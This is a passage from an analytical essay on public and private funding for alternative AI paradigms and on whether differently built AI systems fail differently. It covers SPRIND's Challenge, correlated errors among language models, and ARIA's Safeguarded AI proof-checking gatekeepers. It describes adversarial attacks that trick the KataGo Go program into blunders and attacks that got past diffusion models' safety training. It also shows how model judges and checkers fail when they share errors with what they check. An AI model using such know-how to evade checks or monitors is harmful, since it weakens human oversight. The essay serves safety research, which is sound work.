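The gap is largest when the comparison is with spending on data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion in May 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year.

| What the money buys | Date | Amount | Multiple of the whole Challenge |
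|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run, if it costs $300 million | To July 2026 | $0.3 billion | 2 |
| Anthropic's research computing | 2025 | $4.1 billion | 29 |
| OpenAI's research computing | 2024 | $5 billion | 35 |
| Anthropic's computing for research and customers | July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | 70 |
| One one-gigawatt data centre | May 2026 | $38 billion | 265 |
| AI investment by the largest cloud companies | 2026, expected | Nearly $700 billion | 4,900 |

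The last row overstates the disadvantage of a new paradigm, because cloud companies rent out much of what they build, and a team with an alternative can rent the same chips by the hour. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers. The research figures are the fairer comparison, but they still show a gap of about thirty to one between a single company and all ten teams together.

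### What a billion euros would buy in 2028

Suppose a leading training run cost $300 million in July 2026. If the cost doubles every year, a run will cost about $1.4 billion by autumn 2028, when the winners of the Challenge go to investors; if it grows 3.5-fold every year, about $5 billion. A billion euros, or $1.15 billion, would not cover even the lower figure, which excludes the experiments that come before the run.

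This explains why SPRIND insists on a tenfold improvement. A team that needed only a tenth of the computation could do the equivalent of that run for between $140 million and $500 million, which a company with a billion euros could afford. But the advantage might not last. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the leading labs' computation grows tenfold in 17 months, which is less than the 24 months the Challenge lasts.

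The leading labs could also adopt the new method. This would be a failure for SPRIND, which wants European companies at the frontier, but it might be the best possible outcome for someone who wants a hedge, because the alternative would no longer be short of money. Which company owns the system doesn't matter for safety. But a lab would adopt the method because it was cheaper or more capable, and could remove its unusual safety properties if they raised its cost or limited its capability.

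### What a small budget can still do

None of these sums makes a small trial pointless. We can estimate how much computation a grant buys with the formula that Denain and Wu use for costs, turned round:

operations = (budget / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Suppose a team spends €1 million of its first €3 million on renting chips. Each chip costs $2 an hour and achieves 25% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. These values are all in the range that Denain and Wu assume. The team gets about 5 × 10^23 operations, somewhat more than OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020.

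This is plenty for a proof of principle. The team could run a series of trials from 10^20 to 10^23 operations to see whether its design gains on the transformer or falls behind as both get bigger. The LSTM comparison showed that a trend in small trials may not continue at larger scale, but the gap in scale is smaller here. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about a thousand times the team's total, and the frontier has advanced since then.

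If a winning team spent its entire €26.5 million on one training run, it would get about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, or a thirty-seventh of the computation used to train Grok 4. The actual figure would be lower because the team also has to pay its staff. The estimate also assumes a design that suits the chips well enough to reach 25% of their peak speed. An architecture that suits them as poorly as the capsule networks Hooker discusses would reach much less, so the teams with the most unusual ideas may get the least computation for their money.

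The gap in money therefore rules out training a general-purpose substitute at frontier scale, unless a new method needs far less money. It doesn't rule out finding such a method. Teams can also still build narrow tools, because a model that predicts sensor readings doesn't have to be trained on law or French. The gap may also have little effect on a checker or a fallback with a limited job.

### Private money for alternatives

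Private investors also fund unfashionable kinds of AI. Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, raised over $1 billion in its first funding round, about seven times the Challenge's budget. SPRIND mentions two more large rounds, both in London, of $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence and $650 million for Recursive Superintelligence. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the Challenge, welcomed them but thought that "three bets aren't enough to win" and wants Europe to have thirty.

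At a conference in July 2026, LeCun argued that young children learn more by looking around them than the largest chatbots can from everything written on the internet (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He proposes world models as the remedy.

In outline, the version LeCun developed at Meta uses one neural network to turn a piece of video into a compact summary and another to predict the summary of a part that is hidden or still to come. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the real one. Because the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. To act, it predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the one whose result comes closest to the goal.

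The best-known evidence that this approach can control a robot comes from Meta in 2025, before AMI existed. Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories used it to pick up new objects and put them down elsewhere, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. This is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is simple, and a factory would not accept a machine that fails one time in five.

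AMI has yet to show that it leads in robotics or any other field. Martin Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press, in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), that the most useful thing world models could offer is a faster and cheaper path to capable robots. World models have not yet provided one. Other companies start from a pretrained model of language and images and train it further to move a robot, so the frontier paradigm is competing in the field where LeCun expects it to do badly.

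The label "world model" is also a poor guide to how a system works. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds world models, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI", and some start-ups use it for video games that generate their own scenery. Many world models use transformers. A donor who wanted different failure modes would have to examine and test a system's design.

Investors still put far more into the leading paradigm. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), about 140 times AMI's first round. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures counts nearly $400 billion in funding for the frontier labs and $15 billion for newer companies pursuing general intelligence. The $15 billion includes companies founded by people from frontier labs, some of which may be using fairly ordinary methods, so different paradigms get less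 than 4% of the frontier labs' total.

Even so, a few billion dollars is enough to give several ideas a serious trial. The more important limit is what investors want. They will back a paradigm that might overtake the frontier, because that would make them rich. They have little reason to back a slower, less capable one whose main advantage is that it fails differently, since most of the benefit would go to people who never paid for it. This is the usual argument for public funding, and a government worried about catastrophe should look for paradigms of this kind.

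### What Germany is buying

Public budgets for AI are small compared with the industry's spending. The European Commission has planned to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes for 2021 to 2027, and the US National Science Foundation was spending roughly $700 million a year on AI research in the mid-2020s. Together, these annual budgets come to less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026. Both support many projects, most of which are unrelated to new paradigms.

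In September 2026 SPRIND and a new Dutch agency, NADI, announced a smaller competition, worth €40 million, to cut the time it takes to design an AI chip from years to weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI*). If it succeeded, developers of an unusual architecture could get a chip that suited it without spending the two or three years and tens of millions of dollars that Hooker estimates. That could help a neglected paradigm more than a grant for renting chips designed for rival paradigms.

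Some governments fund alternatives with safety in mind. Canada and Germany have committed money to LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, and Britain's research agency ARIA has a programme called Safeguarded AI. SPRIND's Challenge instead aims to close the gap with the United States and China and reduce technological dependence, according to Tech.eu's *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms*.

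The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 gave Europe good reason to worry about dependence. A capable European lab would hedge against another such order, but it could do so with an ordinary language model. SPRIND favours new paradigms because it believes Europe can't afford to win with the old one.

Any protection against misaligned AI would therefore be a by-product. SPRIND asks for a tenfold improvement in performance, and a system that learns from a tenth of the data is no more likely to accept being switched off. Such an improvement could even add to the danger. If a team finds a much cheaper way to build powerful AI and everyone adopts it, more developers will be able to build dangerous systems, using a method that safety researchers have had little time to study.

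## Whether different designs fail differently: software, Go programs and language models

A new paradigm that wins funding for its performance could still reduce risk, if building AI differently is enough to make it fail differently. Engineers have relied on this idea for decades. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several AI models in parallel and acting only on what enough of them agree on. It uses a rule from distributed computing that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, even if the faulty ones are malicious, so four models can tolerate one bad one. The paper recommends models with different algorithms, training data, hardware and suppliers, so that they "won't all make the same mistakes".

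If a single cause can make two of the four models fail, four are no longer enough. Researchers have tested how often this happens in ordinary software, in programs that play Go and in language models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The oldest evidence concerns N-version programming, an idea from 1978. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

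In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

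The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 tests with more than one failure. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

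The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

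Differences in background gave little protection against shared faults. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones behind.

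The extra versions were still of some use. Knight and Leveson's tables provide enough data to calculate how often a majority of three randomly chosen versions would fail.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| At least two of three versions, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| At least two of three versions, as observed | 37 |

Three versions were about 19 times as reliable as one, but about 34 times less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. The figure of 37 is a little pessimistic because a program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test by making different mistakes.

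The same tables give a value for c, the term in the risk-reduction formula for the chance that the alternative fails when the main system does. When one version failed, another version picked at random also failed about 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times its usual failure rate, but the second version was still right in 98 cases out of 100. The 1.8% average is misleadingly low, because one poor program accounts for half of all the failures and nearly always failed alone. Still, the second version could be well worth having even though the failures could be far from independent.

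Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper acknowledged that the experiment covered only one problem, that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and that most of the programmers had little experience outside their degree courses. All of them also used the same programming language, so their programs differed much less than two AI paradigms do.

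Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Suppose that two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Nobody can wait long enough to find out whether joint failures are more common than that. The same difficulty applies to AI catastrophes, so anyone who believes that a new paradigm would avoid one has to argue from what would cause the catastrophe.

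Language models have revived interest in N-version programming because they make extra versions easy to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Different students wrote the versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but if one model writes them all, they can all contain the kinds of mistakes that model tends to make.

### A weak Go player that beat a superhuman one

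KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders, typically misjudging whether a large ring of stones was safe. Human amateurs could beat the adversaries easily.

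The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without retraining. Human experts could learn it and beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. So programs from different developers shared a failure that ordinary play had not revealed.

This is good evidence that a weaker system can expose flaws in a stronger one. But the adversary had advantages that a checker may lack in daily use. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves. A developer could arrange this when testing a model before release, but it would be harder to arrange for a checker that must judge each action of a changing system as it happens. Attackers can also use this method to find flaws to exploit.

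The adversary used the same kind of neural network and the same kind of search as KataGo. It differed in its objective, which was to beat one opponent rather than to play well in general.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's core weakness survived the obvious repair, which is to train it on the positions that defeat it. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, tried three defences, including a version of KataGo whose developer had added positions of this type to its training and another version that they repeatedly retrained, each time against a newly trained adversary.

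The third defence was a different architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. This might have caused the vulnerability, since the safety of a large ring depends on stones that are far apart. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so the researchers trained a superhuman Go program with one. They then trained new adversaries against all three defences.

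| Defence | Games won by a fresh adversary |
|---|---|
| Extra training on dangerous positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the old attacks, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original trick. The exact percentages depend on how far the defending program searches ahead, so they matter less than the pattern. These results describe Go programs from 2022 to 2024 and don't show how well newer ones would resist attack.

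Changing only the architecture therefore left the program open to much the same kind of attack. The new program still learned by playing against itself and still relied on search. A program that plays against copies of itself may seldom encounter this trap, and so get little practice at escaping it. The training process is a plausible common cause, although the experiment didn't isolate it.

### How often language models share mistakes

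Go programs have to find good moves, but language models mostly learn from what people have written, and different companies use much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest measurement of this. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For every pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

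| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | If models guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement arises because the writers of multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer, which two quite different systems could both choose. But some pairs agreed much more than others. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both would have gained almost no diversity.

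On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Models with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often. "Architecture" here means a family such as Llama. Most of these families are variants of the transformer, and models in one family often share training data or even starting weights, so the 8 points don't measure the effect of switching to a different paradigm, or even of architecture alone.

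Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In a simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere, but when the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have deserved rejection by every firm. Even so, using several models gave applicants far fewer separate chances than the number of firms would suggest.

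### Whether better models are more alike

The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, which is a worse sign for the frontier. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often, when both were wrong, than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points.

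Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. A fair measure has to remove this agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

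A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues also accounted for the probability each model gave each answer. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both test collections. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

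Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. Accurate models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on those. Mistakes in the answer key are another possible explanation. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and both studies will count it as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may prefer those that are nearly right. Some of the convergence may therefore be on correct or nearly correct answers, which is no reason for alarm.

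Both studies also used models that are now old, and neither shows that the trend has continued to the frontier of late 2026. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, from September 2026, includes newer models, but it tests whether models that write differently also make different mistakes when accuracy is held fixed, not whether the trend has continued.

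The method uses file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. The researchers collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of each pair of models compressed together. They then shuffled the characters in each response, repeated the measurement, and removed the part of the original result that could be predicted from the shuffled text. The remainder reflected the order and structure of the writing rather than its length or mix of characters.

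They compared these scores with the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. On every benchmark, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The effect is modest, with an average correlation of −0.216, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. The correlation shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with two better measures of meaning.

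Differences in how models wrote were still useful in a vote. The researchers selected groups of five models that wrote differently and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. Per 100 questions, the selected groups averaged 11.4 wrong majority answers and 72.4 correct ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for the others. The fifth of pairs that differed most still shared wrong answers more often than chance, though about half as much as the most similar fifth. The researchers suspect there was little diversity to exploit because developers use similar data, architectures and training methods, and may train models on each other's outputs.

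All these studies use questions with known answers. Their results are good evidence about shared gaps in knowledge and reasoning, and about how reliable a checker would be on similar tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether two paradigms would become misaligned together, because two models can make the same mistake about chemistry without both deceiving their developers, or make different mistakes and both deceive them.

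### When one model judges or teaches another

Shared mistakes matter most directly when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company or family as a judge, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted mistakes they would also have made. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Any weak checker that compares answers with its own will likewise reject some of a stronger system's correct answers.

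Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without showing them the correct solutions. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, passed 71% of the answers from its 7-billion-parameter relative. It passed only 67% from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%. The bias toward similar models extended beyond the judge's own family. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was between 0.35 and 0.65.

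A model may also learn more from a teacher unlike itself. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from labels produced by a smaller one. Goel and colleagues tried 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found that the student gained more on tasks where it had less in common with its teacher. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy.

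The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before this training to 82.5% after it. Some of the improvement came from knowledge that only the teacher had. The student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but that the larger model got wrong even after training on the true answers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a small, unusual system to supervise a large one, but calling the teachers "weak" is misleading. Although they were smaller than the students, they had already trained for the task and were 4.1 points more accurate than the students were at the start. The experiment shows that a small specialist can be useful, but not that a system can teach a subject in which it is well behind its student.

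### Diffusion language models

Text diffusion models start with a whole passage whose words are all hidden or scrambled. They guess many of the words at once, keep the guesses with the highest confidence scores, and revise the rest over several steps. This parallel work can make them very fast. They can also use later words in the passage to fill in earlier ones.

Diffusion language models are competitive in some uses but still trail the frontier. In 2025, research models with about 8 billion parameters nearly matched the performance of ordinary models of the same size, and Google showed an experimental diffusion version of Gemini that was much faster than its usual models. Developers mostly promote diffusion models for their speed. As far as the leading companies have disclosed, none of the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 is a diffusion model.

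Diffusion models would be a natural way to test whether models that don't write word by word make different mistakes. No published study appears to compare how often diffusion models and ordinary models of equal accuracy choose the same wrong answers. Such a study would require few resources, because Goel and colleagues' measure can be calculated from the models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions, although it works better with the probabilities the models assign to each option as well.

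Security researchers reported in 2025 that certain attacks succeeded against diffusion models, even when the models had safety training, by exploiting their ability to fill gaps in a text. Ordinary models don't write this way, so the attacks would not work on them in the same form. But a diffusion model is a good hedge only if it lacks the weaknesses of ordinary models, and it could have those as well as its own.

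Diffusion models are likely to share many failures with other language models, because they learn from much the same text and then go through similar training to follow instructions. Some developers start with the weights of an ordinary language model and retrain it to write by diffusion, so the new model inherits what the old one had learned, including some of its errors. Goel and colleagues looked briefly at Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text, as an LSTM does. They concluded that using such an architecture "may not be enough to increase diversity".

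### Which differences seem to matter

The evidence for relying on a different architecture alone is poor. Switching to a vision transformer did not fix the Go program's weakness, and Goel and colleagues found little sign that switching to Mamba makes a language model fail differently. Both tests changed the network but kept most of the training process, so they are weaker evidence about a paradigm that changes everything at once.

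A different objective looks more promising. An ordinary network trained to beat KataGo, rather than to play well, found a flaw that years of self-play had missed. This supports building systems to find another system's errors. But a system trained this narrowly is a poor substitute for the one it attacks, as the adversary's weak play shows.

Training data is probably important, but none of these studies changed only the data. The strongest argument that it matters is causal. If every document that a model learns from contains the same falsehood, a different network will probably learn it too, while a system that gets its information from somewhere else might detect it. deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with one module that uses cameras and another that uses radar. Something that blinds the cameras needn't affect the radar, and an engineer can see why without collecting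 accident statistics.

Knight and Leveson similarly thought it unwise to have people write software separately and just hope that their programs would differ. Hardware designers look for causes that could make several parts fail together, then change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. For AI, this would mean first identifying the failure to protect against. A paradigm that avoids human-written text might protect against errors in that text, but not against a flaw in a reward signal that both systems trained on.

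### Being close to the frontier or independent of it

The weaker an alternative is, the less useful its judgement will be. But if errors really do become more alike as systems improve, an alternative that catches up may lose the independence that made it worth having. Suppose a frontier model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A checker answers the same questions and raises an alarm whenever it disagrees. The numbers below are invented.

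| Checker | Its accuracy | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the frontier, with similar errors | 90% | 30 | 30 |
| Weaker, with independent errors | 70% | 70 | 270 |
| Close to the frontier, with independent errors | 90% | 90 | 90 |

The weaker checker catches more than twice as many errors as the similar one, but somebody has to look into 340 alarms instead of 60. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much disruption an alarm causes. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. A false alarm there delays a train, which is much better than a collision. An office that uses an AI agent to answer email would soon switch off a checker that interrupted it so often.

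For some tasks, the quality of each model matters more than diversity among models. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model. The recent models were more alike than randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of independence. This may well be the usual result for everyday work, where the goal isn't to prevent a rare disaster.

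The third checker in the table would be the best, because it catches the most errors with far fewer false alarms than the weaker one. Whether anyone can build it depends on why accurate models make similar mistakes. Good systems may inevitably converge because they all model the same world. Goel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the internal representations of capable models become more alike, even across text and images. If they do converge, their remaining mistakes may come from features of the problem that mislead everyone, like the geometry that Knight and Leveson's students got wrong.

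The models may instead be alike because their makers copy each other. In that case, a paradigm with its own data and objectives could approach the frontier and stay independent. The studies can't show which explanation is right, because they include almost no accurate models from outside the leading paradigm. Until they include more, a funder should measure an alternative's independence again at each stage of its growth, because a small prototype's unusual mistakes may only reflect its weakness and could disappear as it improves.

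## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and the use of proof checkers

Programmers have already built a checker for mathematics that is accurate and independent of the systems it checks. A proof checker is ordinary software that compares every step of a proof with fixed rules of logic. It isn't trained on human text, so it can't pick up the mistakes that language models share. But it works only on claims written in a formal language, a notation precise enough for a computer to interpret every symbol.

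Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set out to use proof checkers on AI systems that act in the physical world. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and is roughly half the size of Germany's Challenge. Less than two years after publishing the plan, ARIA abandoned a large part of it because frontier models were improving so fast, though the same progress made the rest more useful.

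### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from the weaknesses of the usual safety tests. Developers put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, or they ask skilled people to provoke it into doing something dangerous. Either method can reveal a problem. A clean result gives little assurance, though, because users will put the model into situations that no tester tried. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a guarantee for every situation in a defined range:

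for every situation C in the range: chance of an unsafe outcome when the AI runs in C ≤ p

To establish this, a developer would need three things:

- A *world model* describes mathematically the part of the world where the AI will act. For a power grid, it would include the power stations, the lines, the demand for electricity and the ways in which each can vary or break. People must be able to read and audit it, unlike the learned world models that LeCun is building.
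- A *specification* defines which outcomes are unsafe and how likely they may be.
- A *proof certificate* contains the evidence that the AI, placed in that world model, meets the specification.

The "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only if a proof checker accepted the certificate.

Under one of Dalrymple's specifications, the AI may have at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing matters because power grids sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as storms, and a controller shouldn't fail the test because of those failures.

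ARIA planned to use frontier models at almost every stage, not to compete with them. Some models, limited to about human-level ability, would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Others, perhaps far more capable than any human, would search for the proof. A training process would turn a frontier model into a controller whose behaviour was easier to verify. Only the proof checker at the end was a different kind of system.

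Dalrymple quoted Sutton's bitter lesson with approval, although it is an obvious objection to a plan built on formal logic. He wanted ARIA's tools to provide a general language for describing systems, without a built-in list of what exists in the world. AI systems and human experts would supply the descriptions.

The programme had three strands, each meant to answer an objection. The first would build tools for writing models and specifications, because sceptics thought nobody could define safety formally in the real world. The second would train AI systems that provably met a specification, because sceptics thought this would cost too much to be competitive. The third would use such a system in a real organisation, because sceptics expected the economy to adopt mainstream AI regardless. This last objection is the parity claim applied to provably safe AI.

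Dalrymple's most ambitious answer to this problem was an international agreement. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he worked out when rival powers would all do better by using their strongest AI only behind gatekeepers. They might agree if the restrictions were needed for less than 15 years and the restricted systems still delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions about what states want, so they aren't forecasts. But they show that an agreement could greatly reduce the value a safe system must deliver, because it would no longer have to compete with unrestricted AI.

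### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He thought frontier companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. When he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

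He cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon shortly after ARIA's decision, at about five hours.

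The doubling time has shortened. The first three rows below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the last comes from METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days |
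| 2024 | About 185 days |
| 2025, to August | About 135 days |
| METR's estimate in November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour.

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be from about 12 to 62 hours.

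Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them two. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Neither problem undermines ARIA's decision, because Dalrymple relied on a run of models that all exceeded expectations.

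Dalrymple needed to forecast AI performance on the kind of task that METR measures best. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid, so developers can train models on these tasks by reinforcement learning. Models do worse where success is hard to define. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what a power company ought to prove is closer to these tasks than to finding a proof.

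The cancelled phase supports the parity claim, because ARIA would have spent £18 million on specialised AI just as general models were acquiring the same skills. But the argument doesn't apply to the proof checker, which becomes more useful as models get better at finding proofs.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. In 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In May she published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which repeated the point about the speed of AI progress and added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient.

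Like any checker, a gatekeeper needs an agreement to use it, because a developer who leaves it out can still cause the disaster. ARIA had also hoped that dangerous AI might never become openly available, but says this turned out to be wrong. People who can run a powerful model on their own computers can run it without a gatekeeper.

The new approach applies proof to the defender's software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, software that controls which data may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall protects its owner even if the attacker's AI has no safeguards. A water company can also install one without persuading any AI developer to cooperate. In the formula for risk reduction, this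 raises u, the chance that the protection is in place where the failure occurs. But the firewall protects only against attacks that would otherwise have come through it.

There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. In its HACMS programme, the US agency DARPA had expert attackers test a helicopter and other systems with verified components. One component was seL4, an operating system core that keeps a computer's programs apart from each other. Ammann reports that the verified components held up under sustained attack.

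The obstacle to machine-checked proofs has been the labour of writing them. The original seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, while ordinary operating systems have tens of millions of lines. ARIA is betting that AI agents can now do most of this work. It invites teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security software with machine-checked proofs, and has a separate partner attack the results to find weaknesses that the proofs don't cover.

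The tools will also help advance frontier AI, because Dalrymple plans to release them openly so that AI companies can use them to train better models. He argues that a proof checker gives a training signal that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every input, while a program that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs. He calls this "a win-win", but speeding up the technology being hedged against is a drawback, even if models trained this way turn out to cheat less.

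### Finding a proof and checking one

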